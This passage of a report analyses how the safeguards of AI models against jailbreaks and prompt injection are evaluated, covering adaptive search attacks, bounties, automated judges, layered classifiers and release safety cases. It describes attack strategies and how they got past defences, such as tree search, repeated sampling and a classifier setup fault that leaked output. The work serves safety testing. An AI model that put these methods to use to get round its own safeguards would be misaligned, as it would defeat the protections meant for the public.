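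| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

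The template closely resembles the fixed prompt in the argument from precedent. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A tester who relied on it would have passed an unprotected model that the search broke on three quarters of the tasks, and would have learned nothing about which defences helped.

The template was more useful on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results put the defences in roughly the same order as the search did, although its attack success rates were far too low and PIGuard and MELON tied at zero. PIGuard resisted the search best, but Gemini completed only 39 per cent of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 per cent without it.

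The template had one try at each task, while the search had up to 800 but seldom needed that many. When the search succeeded against the undefended models, it took a median of 13 queries for Gemini and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

The search used only 80 of the benchmark's tasks. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack could not have succeeded on most of the chosen tasks. They note that such defences suit only some kinds of work. Their results show that 12 defences were much weaker than reported, but not that every possible defence is weak.

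### One contest, two success rates

Alongside these tests, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program attempted 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every one of them, while the search program succeeded in 69 per cent.

This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a search program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the program, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did.

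Success rates per submission were much lower. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of submissions worked, depending on how much reasoning the model did, but the defence's failure rate was 100 per cent when measured by whether anybody got through. The 100 per cent figure matters more for certification because others can copy a single success. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, a tester who sent one submission and stopped would almost always have recorded a pass.

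Success rates per submission also depend on who took part and how hard they tried. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7 per cent with it. Different people probably attempted the two versions, or the same people had practised, since the defence is unlikely to have helped attackers that much.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests

The AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a much larger study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The lab tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and published its first results in June 2026. It later added Fable 5.1 and had a new panel of five AI judges reassess the apparent successes. An attack now counts as successful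 only if at least four of the five judges agree.

The lab used fixed templates, one-shot persuasion (in which an attacker model rewrites each request once) and tree search (in which the attacker model tries several lines of attack and develops the best ones). It also ran another iterative attack, but covered only some of the categories. The results for the other three were:

| Attack | What counts as one attempt | Attempts per model | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
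|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | One template applied to one request | 46,956 | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | One rewritten request | 7,826 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | A whole search for one request | 7,826 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

On Opus 4.8, tree search was at least eight times as effective per request as the templates. The ratio seems to be 50 because the lab tried six templates on every request and counted each one separately, for a total of 46,956 attempts. The templates succeeded 80 times, so they broke at most 1.0 per cent of the requests, and fewer if some successes were on the same request. On Fable 5, counting by request reduces the ratio from about 140 to about 23.

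Each tree search counted as one attempt but could send up to 36 prompts for one request, because it had three steps and kept at most four lines of attack, each with three new prompts per step. If each prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of 0.25 per cent would be enough to produce the 8.52 per cent success rate. That per-prompt chance is not much higher than the 0.17 per cent for a template, so the totals alone don't show that the search produced much better prompts.

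The timing of the successes suggests that it did. The lab's original panel of three judges confirmed 477 successful searches against Fable 5, and 247 of them succeeded at the first step, with at most 12 prompts. That is about 0.26 per cent per prompt, roughly six times the rate for the templates.

In this kind of search, the attacker model normally writes its first prompts before it sees any reply, so about half of the "adaptive" attack's successes on Fable 5 seem not to have depended on feedback. Much of the advantage probably came from having a capable model write a new prompt for each request instead of using the same template for every request.

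The results for Fable 5.1 support this. One-shot persuasion did nearly as well as the full search, even though it uses no feedback from the target. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reserves "dynamic" for attacks that search repeatedly against the target, so one-shot persuasion would count as static. By that definition, the weakness of the old templates is little evidence that static attacks in general are weak.

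Fable 5.1 was also less robust than Fable 5, the model it replaced. One-shot persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1, though the lab had switched to a newer attacker model between the tests, which may explain part of the increase. The switch can't easily explain all the results, because tree search on requests that endanger children succeeded only about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and a stronger attacker should not lower the success rate.

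The lab took its tree search from earlier work, and an expert who redesigned it for Claude's safeguards might get much higher success rates. However, the lab did not reproduce all the protections around a model in a finished product, such as extra output filters and account monitoring, which would stop some of the attacks.

### When a refusal looks like robustness

Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0 per cent of the persuasion and search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4 per cent and Fable 5 to 56.1 per cent. The judges can't find anything harmful in an empty reply, so a model that returns many of them gets a better score.

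Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7 per cent on Fable 5 and 12.1 per cent on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears. The differences remain for one-shot persuasion, which succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.7 per cent on Fable 5 and 9.5 per cent on Fable 5.1.

The rate that includes empty replies is better for estimating how much harmful material gets out, since a blocked request does no harm. The rate that leaves them out is better for estimating what would happen if attackers found a way past the block. Because all 7,826 requests were harmful, a model that never answered anybody would get a perfect score on this test, and the results don't show how many honest users Fable 5 would also have turned away.

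### More tries or better tries

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker can achieve by repetition alone. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and now old open model. Their strictest judge found no successes when they sent each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when they sent each one 100 times at ordinary settings. One of the team also read the answers and put the figure at about 42 per cent, though without formal criteria.

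They also showed that the number of answers allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. One attack scored 32 per cent with a single answer per request, while another scored 64 per cent with up to 25. When the team allowed both up to five answers, the first scored 66 per cent and the second 16 per cent. The second attack also had fewer starting points in this test, so the number of answers doesn't fully explain the reversal. The team tried this on only one small model, Vicuna, with 50 requests, but any comparison of success rates measured under different limits has the same problem.

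To measure what feedback adds, researchers have to give fixed and adaptive attackers the same number of tries. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) did this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, as part of a benchmark for models that handle outside material. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as keeping a password secret or judging a paper whose author has slipped in a forged review score. An attacker model gets up to 15 rounds and sees the earlier replies, while the defending model starts afresh each round. Each of three attackers faced each of three defenders five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles.

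In the first round, the attackers succeeded in none of the battles against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0 per cent of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By round 15, the rates had risen to 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent respectively, and they were still rising when the battles ended. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives slightly higher rates, from 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.

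The rates in the first round are very low partly because of the design. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, so a scenario in which the first prompt succeeded would not have suited their purpose.

Their control experiment is better evidence for the value of feedback. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while an attacker without this history won none of 36. Both had 15 tries, so extra tries can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from variety, since a model that can't remember its earlier prompts probably keeps writing similar ones.

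This seems to conflict with the Italian results, where half of the successful searches on Fable 5 needed only one step, but the difference is probably due to the targets. Some harmful requests need only better wording, which a capable attacker can often supply immediately. Jain and colleagues chose tasks where the first idea usually fails, so an attacker has to learn from its failures.

In another experiment, the researchers replayed the prompts from 62 successful battles unchanged, three times on each model. The replays succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time on the model that had originally lost, but only 11.8 per cent on the other two. Stored attacks therefore test the model they originally beat much more severely than they test other models.

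The stored attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays on Gemini, while those that had worked on Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 replays on GPT-5.4. Gemini was the weaker model overall, so testers who want a stored set of attacks to stay useful should probably collect it from the most robust models they can break.

### A gap measured on different tasks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On one small open model, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

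The researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, tested the adaptive attacks on only 40. They chose those 40 from cases where a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, so the adaptive attacks had easier targets. Suppose that half of the 420 cases were vulnerable in this way and that the fixed attacks succeeded only on those. Their success rate on the vulnerable half would then be 43.4 per cent, slightly higher than the adaptive rate, and the whole gap would be a result of the selection. This is only an illustration, and other experiments make a real gap likely, but this comparison can't show how large it is. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have avoided this problem.

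He and colleagues were mainly presenting their own defence, which kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks from earlier work below 10 per cent. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good before anyone designed an attack for them.

### Errors by automated judges

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so all the larger studies use programs to decide which attacks worked. These programs disagree widely. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated one family of attacks in two ways. A program that counted every answer without a common refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0 per cent. A language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7 per cent. The team read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

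A search for refusal phrases can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. The Italian lab read a sample of answers that all five judges had classified as harmful. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal or a similar disclaimer but then gave the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening would have misclassified these answers.

The lab's main results changed considerably when it changed its judges. The original panel had three judges and required two votes, but the most lenient judge accepted 99 to 100 per cent of the cases it saw, so in effect a case needed only one vote from the other two. Tree search scored 11.51 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 6.10 per cent on Fable 5 with that panel, compared with 8.52 and 5.02 per cent with the new one.

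The threshold matters even more. For persuasion and search together, the rate on Opus 4.8 is 10.4 per cent if one of the five judges is enough and 1.4 per cent if all five must agree. Fable 5 is the most robust of the three models at every threshold, but the weakest is Opus 4.8 when the threshold is lenient and Fable 5.1 when it is strict.

Judges' errors can also make adaptive attacks look better than they are. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against people's verdicts on 600 answers. It wrongly reported a success for 2.3 per cent of the answers that people had rejected. If a search produced 36 failed answers and the judge's errors were independent, it would report at least one false success 57 per cent of the time:

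```
1 − (1 − 0.023)^36 = 0.57
```

The real figure should be much lower, because most failed answers are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But a search guided by a judge's score will tend to find that judge's mistakes, while a stored attack can benefit from them only by luck. Nasr and colleagues saw one of their attack programs learn to raise its score without achieving anything useful, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

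The judge that Timm and colleagues used also missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes, which made the models look safer. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75 per cent of the requests in some field, such as chemical weapons. If the judge missed the same share of successes for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work about 98 per cent of the time to reach that threshold. The share can't have been the same for every attack, because hundreds of attacks on the weaker models did reach the threshold. But a jailbreak that works on 80 per cent of requests could easily have been left out of the count of universal jailbreaks.

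### What a fixed set measures well

Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, because repeated searches against every model would have cost too much. They took 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. The numbers of universal jailbreaks they found in July 2026 were:

| Model | Among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
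|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

A static test can therefore separate models that resist known attacks from models that don't. A failure is conclusive for practical purposes, since anyone using the same public techniques could repeat it. A pass is less conclusive. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the test a floor and says that a model without a universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

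Even this test was much broader than a set of copied prompts. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the best-known wordings. Testers can also keep their attacks secret so that developers can't train a model on the exact test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses published attacks but keeps its selection secret.

Fixed sets are also good for finding regressions, which are faults in a new version that the old one did not have. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that the expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many as before, or more, in each of the other four fields. Because the attacks were the same, the testers could attribute the changes to the model. The Italian lab could not do this with Fable 5.1 because its attacker had changed too. If the lab had also sent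 Fable 5.1 the prompts it wrote for Fable 5, it could have separated the effects of the two changes.

An increase in successes on a fixed set of attacks is more informative than a decrease. 0DIN, a company that pays people for reports of jailbreaks, tested jailbreaks from its catalogue on successive Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the company had to stop testing Fable 5 early. The models have clearly become better at resisting these particular attacks. But the replays by Jain and colleagues showed that attacks found on an old model often fail on a different one, so some of the fall would probably have happened even if the models had become no harder to break. To find out how much harder Fable 5 is to break, someone has to write new attacks for it.

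## How the safeguards of deployed models are tested

### The MLCommons benchmark

Writing new attacks for a model takes skilled people and a lot of time, so testers usually start with a method that needs less of both. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Its attacks are fixed beforehand, so nobody revises a prompt after seeing the model's answer. Testers send the model 264 plain harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy, and then send versions reworked with known jailbreak techniques. Every prompt starts a new conversation.

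Pairing plain and reworked requests separates the effect of the jailbreaks from the model's ordinary behaviour. The main measure is the resilience gap:

```
resilience gap = safe answers to plain requests (%) − safe answers under attack (%)
```

Eight models each received 24 plain requests in the violent crime category, and three of their 192 answers (1.56 per cent) were unsafe. Under attack, the unsafe share rose to 16.67 per cent, an increase of 15.11 percentage points. Across all categories, the unsafe share rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, an increase of 7.57 points.

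MLCommons bases its grade for jailbreak resistance on how often a model gives unsafe answers under attack, because a model can be unsafe even if the gap between its rates of unsafe answers to plain and reworked requests is small. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of plain requests and 12 per cent of reworked ones, while another goes from 30 to 35 per cent. The second has half the gap, but it is nearly three times as likely to give an unsafe answer under attack. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, so the jailbreaks seemed to make them safer. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the reworked requests, or given answers that the automated judge couldn't decode. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* doesn't establish which explanation is right.

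The judge is a serious weakness. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. The second figure can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because a judge with that error rate would flag at least 37.9 per cent of answers even from a perfect model. The human-labelled answers came from jailbreak attempts, and were probably harder to judge than the plain refusals that make up much of the benchmark. The judge's error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, so nobody can correct the results for it.

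The grades are also a poor basis for certifying a safeguard. Most compare a model with a reference model, so "Very Good" means only that the model gave unsafe answers at most half as often as the reference model. The top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of 0.1 per cent or less. On 264 plain requests, this means no unsafe answers, since one would be 0.38 per cent. But by the formula for n failed attempts, a perfect score on 264 random requests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.1 per cent.

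All eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. MLCommons left out closed models in this release, partly because their terms of service may forbid such attacks. The results therefore provide little evidence about commercial products that add classifiers and account monitoring around the model.

### Bounties with a fixed list of questions

The closest modern counterpart of the challenge message is a bounty like the one Anthropic held for an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers. To build the classifiers, the company writes rules about permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples from them, and trains the classifiers on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the bounty.

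The bounty used a fixed list of ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They could send any prompts they liked, and Anthropic described the system's design to them, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. For most of the programme they could also submit a jailbreak, learn which of the resulting answers had passed, and try once more. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The top prize was $15,000.

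None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no red-teamer got more than six questions answered, even with all their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their red-teamers hadn't found a universal jailbreak.

The writer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because they were worried about people without expertise who need help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If such a person has a 60 per cent chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 per cent.

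This defence is weaker if attackers share what they find. Even the hardest of the ten questions fell in four reports, at the half-detail standard. The participants as a group had therefore got past the safeguard on every question, though no single report had. Sharma and colleagues combined the reports of each person but not those of different people, and a real attacker could collect jailbreaks from several sources. (They also thought that many of the passing answers were less useful than their scores suggested.)

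One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. A fault in Anthropic's setup of the system let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this, because the classifier had worked. That was fair in a test of the classifiers, but a certificate for the whole product would have to count it, since an attacker doesn't care which part failed.

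The early version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it easier to defend and impossible to sell. Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and, from 3 to 10 February 2025, invited the public to attack a guarded model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, gives the results. The two tests compare as follows:

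| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's test. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The company would have reported a pass if it had planned to test for only five days.

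The demonstration doesn't contradict the earlier bounty's result, because 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak didn't rule out finding one in the next few thousand. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate per hour, the bounty's result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours. The demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well below that limit. The comparison is rough, since the systems differed.

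Anthropic points out that two conditions helped the public participants. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions out. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, so attackers had a fixed target, as Friedman's team did with Birkhahn's message. In normal service, Anthropic could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and then updated the classifiers.

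Later bounties are more like a standing arrangement. Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 in May 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its unreleased classifiers. When that programme ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums.

A system that needs less compute followed in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this system refused only 0.05 per cent of production traffic, and that no attack in more than 1,700 hours of testing got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a good result for a system with so few refusals. But the first bounty required only half that detail for an answer to count as successful, so the two failures to find a universal jailbreak aren't directly comparable.

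### Government testers

Developers also give government specialists early access. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their system. The acknowledgement shows that the testing took place, but a buyer would also need to know how many people did it, how long they spent and what they found.

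Secrecy about the methods is partly deliberate. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, reported that the UK institute would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and would publish only selected results. As a result, outsiders can't estimate the tests' catch rate.

The institute broke every system it tested up to December 2025, which suggests that if its staff fail to break a safeguard, that is stronger evidence that the safeguard works than a failure by a crowd of unknown skill. Even so, techUK reported that the institute did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe". UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the discovery of new ways round safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users get out of a model.

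### Measuring several layers together

A commercial model has several safeguards, and a tester who examines them one by one may badly misjudge the whole. Suppose that each of two classifiers lets through 10 per cent of jailbreaks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 per cent should get past both. But classifiers often fail on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each layer and ρ is the correlation between their failures:

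```
share past both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. The second classifier still helps, but the pair lets through 5.5 times the 1 per cent calculated by simple multiplication.

Measuring the correlation is harder than it looks, because testers can mean three different things by it:

- They can attack each layer separately, with prompts written for that layer, and see which forbidden requests get past both. This doesn't show that any one prompt would.
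- They can send the same prompts to both layers and count the joint failures. The formula requires this measurement.
- They can attack the assembled system. Only this shows what a real attacker would achieve, because one layer may alter what the next one receives, and the attacker can design a prompt with all of them in mind.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried all three on seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small and old open model. Their main attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time with no safeguard. One safeguard, a separate classifier, cut this to 3 per cent, another cut it to 65 per cent, and the other five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack then got past the classifier 19 per cent of the time, with a thirtieth of the search effort. Estimates from the separate layers were also too low wherever the researchers could usefully compare them with the whole system. The estimated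 rate of wrongly refused harmless requests was also too low, at 60 per cent of a test set, when the system actually refused 83 per cent.

One of the useless safeguards was a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether a prompt is harmful. On ordinary test data, it scored 0.93 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It blocked none of the attacks that the researchers had designed to get past it.

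Google DeepMind uses more advanced probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with hacking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on existing jailbreaks and on attacks from an automated red-teaming program, none of which they had used in training. They also tested a layered system in which the probe, which uses little compute, decides the clear cases and passes fewer than 10 per cent of prompts to a full language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Deploying the probes was still sensible, because they can stop a lot of ordinary misuse, but it shouldn't be read as a claim that they resist experts.

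Sharma and colleagues measured their layers by the second method. They took a random tenth of the queries from the bounty and sent them to four versions of the system:

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

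The classifiers clearly provided most of the protection against these prompts. The first figure is low even with no safeguards, probably because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers. Nobody wrote new prompts for each version, so the table shows only what each layer added against this set of attacks. An attacker who faced only refusal training would probably do much better than 14 per cent.

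### From test results to a release decision

A company can't decide from a success rate alone whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute wants developers to justify their final judgement of the safeguards in writing. It also wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's. Its principles cover safeguards that keep dangerous users out, safeguards that stop a model from helping them, and safeguards that keep both kinds working over time.

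Such a justification can be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers in other fields already write safety cases, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes them its goal for addressing misuse. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, three of whom worked at the UK institute, work through one for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025).

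The developer of a deployed model measures how long a safeguard delays an attacker. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid red-teamers then try to get them answered by any method, and the developer records how many requests each person has got through after each hour. The red-teamers must be at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers the developer is worried about, who are novices with less than $30,000. Banning red-teamers would interrupt their search, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their total the time a separate team needed to get a new account. All the other layers except the fastest repairs can stay in place during the test, so this method largely avoids the problem of combining results from layers tested separately.

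The next step is to estimate risk from the delay. In a simplified example with invented figures, twenty people a year start a project that needs 100 harmful answers, and 5 per cent of those who get all the answers succeed. With an unguarded model the work takes 20 days, and 60 per cent of the twenty are willing to spend that long. The safeguards add 60 days, and only 10 per cent are willing to spend the full 80.

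```
unguarded model   20 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.6 successes a year
guarded model     20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1 successes a year
```

If there would be 0.04 successes a year without any AI model, the guarded model adds 0.06 a year and the unguarded one adds 0.56. A developer with a limit of 0.1 extra successes a year could release the guarded model but not the unguarded one. In practice, the developer would also multiply these numbers by the expected damage of a success.

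The calculation shows why a single test before release isn't enough. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that cuts the delay from 60 days to one, the guarded model becomes almost as dangerous as the unguarded one. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, and require the developer to reduce the risk within a month if it seems likely to pass the limit. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the harmful projects were slow. An attack that needs only a few answers or a few days would not leave that margin, and they leave such cases unsolved.

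Most of the numbers in a real safety case would be guesses, especially how many people attempt such a project and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model, but it is still useful because a critic can challenge a particular number instead of arguing about whether the AI model is "safe". They describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

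### What the EU code asks

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, including by running and documenting adversarial tests. These companies must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

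The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may show compliance in other ways. Companies that sign it promise to base the decision to release a model on whether its large-scale risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets out this commitment beside the companies' own policies.

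Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. One fixed prompt can't conclusively rule out the risk of jailbreaks, so it would not qualify for this exception. The code doesn't list prompts that a model must refuse, but signatories recognise that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work.

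An appendix to the code is more specific about how hard testers must try. When they try to bring out what a model can do, they must use methods that match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the summary in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), another Future of Life Institute table. The appendix is mainly about measuring dangerous abilities, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards, so testers should rewrite failed prompts if likely misusers can.

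### Anthropic's pause on releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model.

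The company has therefore tied its releases to the general state of its safety measures. This condition is broader than passing a given test, but also vaguer, since Anthropic decides when the measures are good enough. Amodei seems to accept that this isn't satisfactory in the long run. In the essay he also called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Licensed testers could provide the third-party assurance that certification requires, though someone would still have to specify what they were certifying.

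### The case for fixed tests

None of these developers, standards bodies or regulators accepts one fixed prompt as enough to certify a model. MLCommons uses hundreds of requests and still grades most models only against a reference. The UK institute accepts results on existing sets of prompts as one kind of evidence among several, and the EU code calls for continuing assessment.

Even so, most of them use fixed tests somewhere, and for good reasons. The first is that fixed tests take less time and money. Anthropic's invited bounty took two months, thousands of hours of participants' time and $95,000 in payments to test one version of one system. A program can send thousands of stored prompts to every new version. Kramár and colleagues compared many probe designs and couldn't have hired a red team for each.

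Fixed tests are also repeatable. Anthropic sent 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts to a model with and without its improved classifiers, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Two bounties can't be compared as cleanly, because different people take part and those who return have learned from the first. But the public demonstration shows the limit of this evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that no single technique in their generated attacks got all ten of their questions answered, yet a participant in the demonstration found a universal jailbreak of a similarly guarded model within a week.

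Comparing models also requires consistent tests. A buyer choosing between two models wants to know how both respond to the same attacks, scored by the same judge, even if neither result predicts what an expert attacker would achieve.

Developers need to know how often their safeguards refuse harmless requests, and a fixed test measures this better than an adaptive one. Ordinary users aren't trying to trigger refusals, so a random sample of their conversations represents them well. Red teams can't measure the refusal rate by looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic used 5,000 randomly sampled conversations to estimate that its improved classifiers raised the rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

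## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later when the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The government had acted after Amazon researchers reported one way past the model's safeguards. As part of its case for restoring the model, Anthropic cited how often a new classifier blocked that technique.

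### The evidence before launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to approved organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive computer security. The decision to sell Fable 5 to everyone therefore depended on its safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red teams hadn't found one either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Another partner sent single harmful requests about hacking, both plain and reworked with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

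SC Media gives more figures from the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. People in the bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a specific task. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were probably automated or small variations on each other. In Anthropic's automated tests, the attacker had 400 turns and could go back and retry whenever the model blocked it. These attacks succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent on the older Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more realistic ones.

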